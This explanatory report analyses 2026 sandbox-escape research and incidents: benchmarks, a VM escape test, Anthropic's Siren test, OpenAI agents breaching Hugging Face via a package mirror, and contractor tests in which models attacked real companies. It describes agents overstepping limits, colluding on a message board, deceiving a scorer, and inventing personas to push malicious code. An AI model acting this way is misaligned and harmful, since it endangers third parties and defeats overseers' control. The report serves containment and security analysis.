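In September 2024 OpenAI (2024) reported that it had given a preview version of its o1 model a hacking challenge that had failed to start. The model found a container management interface that a misconfiguration had left open and used it to finish the task. Researchers have since tested agents and sandboxes more systematically. In the tests closest to a real escape, they told the agent to get out, so the results measure its ability to escape. The best evidence on how often an agent would leave while doing some other job is a study that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2026.

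### Containers with known weaknesses

In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape tasks. Four tasks concern orchestration software, eight the container engine and runtime, and six the host's kernel. Every task contains a publicly documented weakness with a known exploit. The agent gets a command line inside a container and has to read a file on the host. It is told to escape, but not which weakness is present. Each container runs inside a VM, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

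The researchers rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced security professional would need. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. Large models did well at levels 1 and 2, which include common misconfigurations such as privileged mode. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5.

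Newer models were soon solving those too. The updated paper adds four models released within two months of the original's publication. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every task at least once in five attempts. The public tasks are therefore now too easy to measure further progress.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
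| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |

The last four percentages are calculated from failure counts and assume that each model made all 90 attempts. These models were also allowed 40 times as many tokens as the earlier ones, and success generally rose with the token limit, so better models account for only part of the improvement. Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar, so cost is unlikely to hold an agent back much.

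Knowing about a flaw can also help an agent. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness a container had, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, but the same hint made little difference to GPT-5 except early in an attempt. A public security notice gives an agent much the same hint, which makes slow patching more dangerous.

In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox while trying an exploit. The other three new models did so in about half to two-thirds of their failures. In a system in real use, a crash would probably attract attention. But the benchmark has no monitoring or intrusion detection, and the agent has no need to be discreet, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent could escape unnoticed.

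While developing the benchmark, the researchers discovered that models had found four unintended escape routes. Two used default login credentials in the VM around the container, and another used a kernel flaw other than the one the task was meant to test. The researchers then disabled password logins, replaced the default keys and removed unneeded kernel features. Default credentials are a well-known misconfiguration, but specialists had left them in a test of sandbox security. Operators with less expertise and tighter deadlines can expect to make similar mistakes.

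A safe setting or an existing patch would have closed the intended route in each of the 18 tasks, so an escape by that route would count as a failure of operation under the rule used here. The success rates apply only to containers with a known hole and don't show how likely an escape is when an operator has closed every known hole.

### A virtual machine at three levels of patching

Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that operators should, as a bare minimum, use a hypervisor with a container inside it. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how a researcher at that security company tested an ordinary VM in August 2026. In that test, mentioned earlier, an agent froze a machine running Firecracker but did not escape from it.

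The researcher told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, to break out of the VM and read a file on the host. After each success, the researcher updated the host's software and let the agent try again.

| State of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing recent updates | A flaw made public a few weeks earlier | The host froze during the attempt |
| Every update from the Linux distribution installed | Flaws whose fixes had not reached the distribution | Escape |
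| Virtualization software rebuilt from the latest source code | Three zero-days and one flaw whose fix had not reached the distribution | Escape |

Trail of Bits counts all three as escapes, but on the unpatched host the agent's exploit froze the machine. The researcher was confident that the exploit would have worked after some revision, which is probably right given what the agent did next. Still, a more exact count would be two demonstrated escapes and one near miss.

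The fully updated host is the most worrying case for an ordinary operator. It ran Debian 12, an older version of Linux that the researcher preferred because it changes slowly. Debian passes on fixes from the developers of the software it includes, sometimes after a long delay. The agent combined two flaws that the developers had already fixed. Only one had a CVE number, so an operator who followed security notices would have had no reason to look for the other fix.

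Under the rule used here, the escape from the updated host was a failure of operation, because the fix for the listed flaw was public and the researcher could have installed it by hand, and did so before the next attempt. The cause was patch lag, even though the researcher had installed every update on offer and most administrators would have called the machine up to date.

The last escape counts as a failure of making because it relied on zero-days. But one of the four flaws the agent combined was in the kernel, and developers had already fixed it. The researcher had rebuilt the virtualization software but not the kernel, and a newer kernel might have stopped this exploit. The fix hadn't reached the distribution because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security issue, so the operator had no warning.

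The agent worked for about 12 hours on the rebuilt host, abandoning approaches that failed and keeping notes on its findings. The researcher gave it little guidance and mainly restarted the machine when it froze. The agent could not use some of the flaws it found, such as one that affected a feature the researcher had turned off.

This was one researcher's test of one model on one machine, so it shows that such escapes are possible but not how often they would happen. The researcher had turned off the host's protections against leaks through the processor, although the agent found those leaks too unreliable to use. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the VM to work, so it could have cheated, but the researcher accepted that risk because the final exploit could be checked afterwards. As in SandboxEscapeBench, there was no active monitoring to stop the agent, and a monitoring team would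 probably have noticed the host repeatedly freezing.

### Ways around a working sandbox

An agent may not need to break its sandbox to get out of it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways out of the sandboxes in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Such tools usually run on a developer's own computer. Their sandboxes let the agent change files in its project and are supposed to protect everything else.

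In almost every case that Cohen and colleagues found, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe. Developers' tools automatically read project files, some of which contain instructions that the tools carry out. Other weaknesses included approving commands by name without checking what they would do, and letting the agent reach a powerful service on the same computer, much like the exposed management sockets described earlier.

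An agent might cause a sandbox escape without intending to. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* names prompt injection as the trigger, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a project's documentation. An agent tricked this way could let the attacker out of the sandbox while trying to do its job.

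Most of these were design flaws. The sandbox enforced its rules, but the rules did not account for programs outside it that trusted the agent's files. The makers have fixed five of the seven. Google gave the two Antigravity reports a lower rating because it considered the problems difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar, which sells protection against this kind of problem, but the fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

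Another startup, AIR, found a weakness in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial tool for running code in isolation. Operators can restrict its network access to a list of approved servers. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR showed an agent could send data to an attacker through an approved server, without contacting the attacker's server directly. This is an indirect path, a route out of a sandbox through a service that the sandbox is allowed to reach. Lampson anticipated the problem with his rule of transitivity, under which the operator has to either confine such a service or trust it.

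AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the weakness, but could not rule it out. AIR said Vercel needed time to work out a fix. Smalley reported in October 2026 that the company had not yet responded to a request for comment.

Both sets of findings came from people looking for weaknesses, so they don't show how often an agent would find such a route unaided. But they show that a test can miss data leaks if it counts only escapes to the host. An agent could fail every task in SandboxEscapeBench and still send data out through an approved server.

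### Whether an agent tries to leave

A model's score on a test of ability depends partly on whether it attempts the task and keeps trying. GPT-5.2 did much worse in SandboxEscapeBench than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills. But it also stopped before using all its tokens in 92 per cent of its failed attempts, whereas Opus 4.5 never did. In a sample of one attempt per task, GPT-5.2 initially refused 4 of the 18 tasks. Its low score may therefore reflect refusals and early stopping as well as a lack of skill, and an operator should not assume that it would do equally badly if it attempted every task and kept trying.

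*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) directly studied whether agents are inclined to leave a sandbox. The Siren test gives Anthropic's Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic now runs the test on new Claude models before deployment.

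*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, by Faisal (2026), describes a test that combines 26 weakened sandboxes with different tasks and pressures to make more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait might be a password, a file or a service that resembles the internet. The instructions never tell the model that it may leave the sandbox. Six models were tested without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, by 杨 (2026), adds that a stronger outer sandbox protected real systems.

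Siren distinguishes reaching outside from misaligned use, which means using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Misaligned use occurred in 25.8 per cent of scenarios with Claude Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent with Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent with the newer Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models. The last four models still reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios.

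The low rates of misaligned use are encouraging, but the higher figures matter more for containment. A sandbox meant to keep an agent inside has failed once the agent gets out, even if the agent then does nothing wrong. The higher figures include unsuccessful attempts, however, so they overstate actual escapes.

Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models behave better. 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. *When an agent can escape*, a commentary by claudenews (2026), reports Anthropic's warning that they may be more cautious because they suspect they are being tested. The rates also come from scenarios designed to be tempting, so they don't show how often Claude escapes in ordinary use.

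How often the models reached outside the sandbox depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Some instructions gave the model wide powers over the computer it was using, or asked for an exhaustive search and a list of the places it had looked. Removing that text lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed it by at most 6 points. This suggests that the models often took broad instructions as permission to look further, rather than trying to escape for its own sake. An operator could easily write such instructions just to get better work out of an agent.

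Clear instructions, by contrast, made the models 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside the sandbox. The researchers named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something the model had not been given. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. When the researchers combined the instructions and the tool with an automatic check on the agent's actions, the models reached outside in at most 3.7 per cent of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5.

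These measures work by changing what the agent tries to do, so they would protect much less against an agent whose user has told it to escape, as in the Trail of Bits test. Siren's results don't show how well the measures would work against hidden instructions from an attacker. Anthropic says they are no substitute for configuring the sandbox correctly and patching it.

Evidence from outside Siren also suggests that agents escape to get a job done. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate review of the company's recent internal evaluations, which found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox tools. It did find that models had used several misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The review relied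 on automated monitors and covered only evaluations that ran inside those tools, but it fits the benchmark's finding that misconfigurations are the easiest way out.

Active monitoring might stop many of these attempts. Anthropic's auto mode automatically checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that when researchers applied auto mode to recordings of misaligned use, it blocked the first command that read or fetched forbidden material in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. But a recording can't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked, and the agent in the Trail of Bits test spent hours looking for another way whenever one failed.

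## OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026: a permitted service became the way out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents had no direct internet connection and escaped through the internal package mirror, which OpenAI had deliberately let them use. OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble back to April.

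### Conditions and decisions, April to July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards turned off to measure how much its models could do at most. Most of the agents involved used a research model that the company never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

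The mirror ran on Artifactory, a package server made by the company JFrog, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

An agent first wrote a file to the server on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not open, though OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent whose task lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

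By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

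The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the flaw that had allowed the takeover and reported the flaw to JFrog. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents were online again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and set up a new message board later that day. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands in 41 of the containers that process users' datasets. They went from one container to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

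Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had stolen them. On 21 July OpenAI announced its part in the attack.

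### How an indirect path works

Artifactory was an indirect path out, like the approved server that AIR used to get data out of Vercel Sandbox. OpenAI's network rules let agents connect to Artifactory to get packages, and let Artifactory connect to the internet to download them. Once an agent could choose what Artifactory fetched, it effectively had an internet connection.

This made much of the sandbox irrelevant. On 9 July an agent gained root in the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, as intended, so it went through Artifactory instead. Other agents had used that route the day before, and no agent is known to have reached the virtual machine by then.

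OpenAI had thought hard about the sandbox itself. On 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk, which the technology news site The Stack later covered. He argued for small VMs over containers and warned that models might try to gain root "in an overzealous fashion". The advice was sound, but a stronger VM would not have closed a route through a service it was allowed to use.

Indirect paths can also connect sandboxes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt believe that Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined the main message board in July, where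 they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once one agent posted a working credential or technique, hundreds of others could use it.

To find indirect paths, an operator has to list every service a sandbox can reach, then everything those services can reach, and so on. This applies Lampson's rule of transitivity. OpenAI had not confined Artifactory, so it was trusting a package server to withstand agents it was testing for their ability to attack software.

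### Sorting the causes

| Condition | Cause | Part in the breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Package server open to both the sandboxes and the internet | Design flaw | The way out, and the agents' means of communication |
| One credential shared by many sandboxes | Design flaw | Helped agents in May and June, but OpenAI removed it on 5 and 6 July, before the breach |
| Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Implementation flaws | Let agents use the server to reach the internet |
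| Warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Drift (outdated threat judgement) | Left the route in place |
| Unknown flaws in Hugging Face's data processing | Implementation flaws | Let agents run commands on its systems |
| Known kernel flaw, unpatched on 19 July | Implementation flaw and patch lag | None, because agents used it later on OpenAI's own network |

The first message board clearly came from a design flaw, because agents built it with the credential OpenAI had given them and without exploiting anything. The route to the internet is harder to classify, since it also required mistakes in Artifactory's code. But the package server was the main barrier on that route, which was a weak design even before anyone found those mistakes.

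Willison (2026) noted on 28 July that the release notes for one Artifactory update list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. The agents may not have used all eight in the incident, because OpenAI's models found further flaws during the review that followed.

On 19 July agents used the kernel flaw to escape from an Artifactory container. Earlier that day they had read 956 stored secrets, and they also gained administrator access to a research cluster. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) dates the flaw's disclosure to 1 July. Red Hat had begun releasing fixes by 6 July and had them for all its affected products by 14 July. OpenAI's system was therefore still vulnerable 18 days after the disclosure. OpenAI has not said which version of Linux it was running, so it is unclear how long a fix had been available to it.

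In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without patching this "weeks-old" flaw. The flaw had been public for less than five days when the rebuilt server came online, so the criticism applies better to 19 July, by which time Hugging Face had already shut the agents out.

Under the rule used here, the May escape was a failure of making, because it depended on the design and on a flaw in Artifactory, and OpenAI mentions no earlier warning. The July escape was a failure of operation, because OpenAI had by then received three warnings about the same server and could have prevented the escape by cutting it off from the internet.

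### Warnings that did not stop the run

At least two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board before July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know the board existed, or did not understand its importance. FirstEnergy had a similar gap between its IT staff and the engineers at Davis-Besse.

The decision on 27 June is harder to explain as a failure to pass on information, because the responders had identified the board themselves. Alderson, a critic of the AI companies' approach to security, points out that the monitoring worked and the responders understood what was happening, and then "the run carried on." By OpenAI's account, the responders accepted that the activity was real and decided that it did not justify stopping the run. Alderson suspects that frequent false alarms make staff stop believing their tools, which may be true in general but doesn't fit that account.

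This looks more like an outdated threat judgement. An agent scanning the network during a hacking test may have seemed to be doing roughly what it was there to do. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had taken over Artifactory the day before, which came to light only on 5 July. OpenAI has not published its reasons for the decision or a risk assessment from before the incident, so outsiders can't tell whether the judgement was ever reasonable. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

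OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says "should have". "Should have" is fairer, given what the responders knew on 27 June.

The July repair dealt with the way agents had become administrators and restricted the requests they could make to Artifactory. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But the server was still connected to the internet, and within two days agents had found another way to use that connection.

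Rebuilding the server erased the agents' messages but not what the model had learned. The timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk by OpenAI, puts the start of the research model's training at 11 June, when the message board and the internet route were both in use. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs behind this model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI restarted its evaluations with the same model, whereas an operator who evicts a human intruder can at least hope that the next one will be a different person.

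OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, which gave them an advantage they won't have with a new kind of misbehaviour. An alert is also useful only if someone then stops the run.

### Unsolvable tasks as a pressure on containment

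Before the incident, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of these tasks probably had no solution, because each requires the agent to attack through one specified flaw and some flaws are not serious enough to allow it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve this way, which is more than the share that OpenAI's models had never solved. Both figures can be right if models had solved some tasks by an unintended route, because OpenAI's scoring did not check the method.

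The effect of a task's difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of working on it for longer. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and an agent with an unsolvable task has reason to keep working. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow. These agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more often they turned to forbidden methods.

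Tasks unrelated to hacking can also create this pressure. The tasks that led agents to Artifactory in May involved a spreadsheet and a protein database. They were impossible only because the agents could not reach the files they needed, and any operator could set such a task by mistake.

The agents in July did not need to break into Hugging Face to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have been enough, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check this, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

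Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were inclined to help other agents.

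OpenAI describes these as difficult tasks "without a safe exit". Anthropic's Siren test suggests that an exit would have helped, since the models tested left their sandboxes much less often when they had clear rules and a way to report problems. But Siren used routine tasks and different models, so the benefit might have been smaller here. A sandbox that holds an agent in tests with feasible tasks may not hold the same agent when its task is impossible.

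### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to AI agents, though the company did not yet know which model they used. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion partly with its own AI, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained many attack commands. The staff ran an open model on their own machines instead.

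*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories and collected many internal credentials. The two accounts are compatible because the repositories and credentials belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers.

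The accounts differ more on motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in July. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had better evidence, because they could study about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer motives from actions. But the three of them could not read all of that material, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule that out. If they are right about the motive, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

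The largest change is between OpenAI's own accounts. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the models had got out through a zero-day. Anyone classifying the incident from that account would have called it a failure of making. The July escape is a failure of operation because of the sighting in late May, the decision on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, all of which became public later.

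No independent investigator has published an assessment of those decisions. Wijk and colleagues agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs. Alderson objects that an independent body most needs to examine these things. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. That part of the account, at least, is credible, since a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes.

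Schneier asks why OpenAI should not face charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

### Which single change would have broken the chain

OpenAI tried several of the obvious repairs in early July, and the agents got around them. When it removed the shared credential, agents built a new message board without it. When it blocked the flaw that had made them administrators, they found other flaws. After it halted and restarted the evaluations, the agents were online again within a day or so.

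Stopping the run on 27 June might therefore have achieved little by itself. It would have given OpenAI more time to investigate, but the company had a similar chance after the outage and still restarted with the internet route in place. That restart, on 7 July, probably mattered more than the decision not to stop ten days earlier.

Leaving out the 198 unsolved tasks would have removed most of the pressure on the agents, but the route would have stayed open to any agent that got stuck on something else. A test of maximum ability also needs some tasks that no model has solved yet. Better protection of the 14 exposed credentials would have slowed the agents, but it depended on people outside OpenAI, and agents were already looking for other ways to get accounts.

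The best candidate is the live connection between the package server and the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that this connection was unnecessary. Agents could instead ask a person or a separate agent for packages, which would then appear in a read-only location. Without the connection, an agent that took over the package server would still have been inside OpenAI's network. If the agents could not write to the store either, they could not have used it to leave each other messages. Removing the connection would have worked even if OpenAI had missed every warning. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes, so it could evidently manage without it.

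Even this change would have broken the chain only if the agents had no other way out. Some of OpenAI's research sandboxes could also reach the internet through a web cache, and on 26 May agents used it to write to Hugging Face with credentials they had found online. OpenAI found no link between that episode and the July attack. A read-only store may also make a task impossible if it lacks a package the task needs, and impossible tasks were what had pushed agents towards Artifactory.

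According to Green, an OpenAI agent has since used a more basic service, the DNS system that looks up internet addresses, to contact a chatbot outside the company indirectly. OpenAI paused some training in September after it caught the agent.

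## Tests connected to the internet by mistake or by choice

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package server to get online. In several other tests that became public in the summer of 2026, agents attacked real people and companies over internet connections that were already open. A contractor had left the connection open by mistake in some of these tests, and a British government institute had provided it on purpose in another.

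### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three happened in tests from Irregular, a contractor that assesses models' hacking skills for several AI companies.

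Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this. The prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target whose name happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, it failed to get the flag from the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

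In the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document that told the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

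The third model, an unreleased research model, lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts its first search had missed, while collecting material for METR to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software made the command fail. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.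 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

At least some of Irregular's tests therefore had a route to the internet from January, about six months before anyone noticed. This was a failure of operation, because ordinary network rules could have sealed the environment. It was probably a misconfiguration, though the published accounts don't explain why the route was open. Anthropic mentions both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the access unintentional, but also says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. If the route was left open after such a test, it would be a case of drift.

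### One contractor and several AI companies

Other AI companies used the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's tests and attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Irregular had told OpenAI about this on 29 July.

Meta's case became public the same week. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*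 notes that Meta has not confirmed those changes or published a full incident report.

Models from several companies seem to have attacked the same website. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Irregular says it had checked the fictional name against real companies but missed this company because its web address was not widely known. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because people keep registering new addresses.

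That check would not have helped with the PyPI package, according to *Your evaluation's fake names should be unclaimable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The package name would have passed because nothing real was using it. An agent can register an unused name, so a name that nobody can claim is safer. Cutting the internet connection would have made both used and unused names harmless.

Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that Irregular gave three incompatible reasons for the clash of names: human oversight, the obscurity of the address, and the possibility that someone registers an address after a test is written. The actual reason affects the remedy, because repeating the check mainly helps if the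 address was registered after the test was written.

### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure in late July. It was testing seven models on simulated networks and had deliberately given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.

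AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The overall rate, 8 per cent of runs, is nearly 2,000 times that of Anthropic's search, but the two figures measure different things. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic has not said how many of its 141,006 runs did. AISI also counted actions that fell well short of a break-in.

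In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. When another user called the code malicious, the agent claimed it had fixed an accidental mistake, but it had actually put in a new malicious version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent had written that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. AISI has found no resulting harm, and says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

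No agent tried to break out of its sandbox. AISI used VMs to keep the agents away from its other systems, and as far as anyone knows the VMs worked. But agents in separate runs could still find one another on the public internet. One agent used GitHub as a message board, much like the one on OpenAI's package server, and left offers to cooperate there. Later agents used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

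AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not tell them what they could do with the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look impossible to complete the task without going out of bounds, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

### AISI's outdated threat judgement

AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is the clearest published example of an outdated threat judgement, because only the models had changed.

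AISI's view that the original decision was reasonable has some support. Open internet access was common in such tests, and AISI says it had never seen an agent target real people like this, although it is still checking its older tests. But it has not published a risk assessment from before the incident. Its admission that it was slow to revisit the decision is easier to accept, because it had reason to know the threat had grown. Its job is to track what new models can do, and OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack four days before AISI's runs began on 25 July.

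This was also a failure of operation. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have used them here. The agents needed to download tools, and they could have done that without being able to open accounts and send messages to strangers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

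### Forms, fees and short links

In October Anthropic disclosed further cases from its own evaluations and internal use, some involving websites of US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and found minimal real-world impact.

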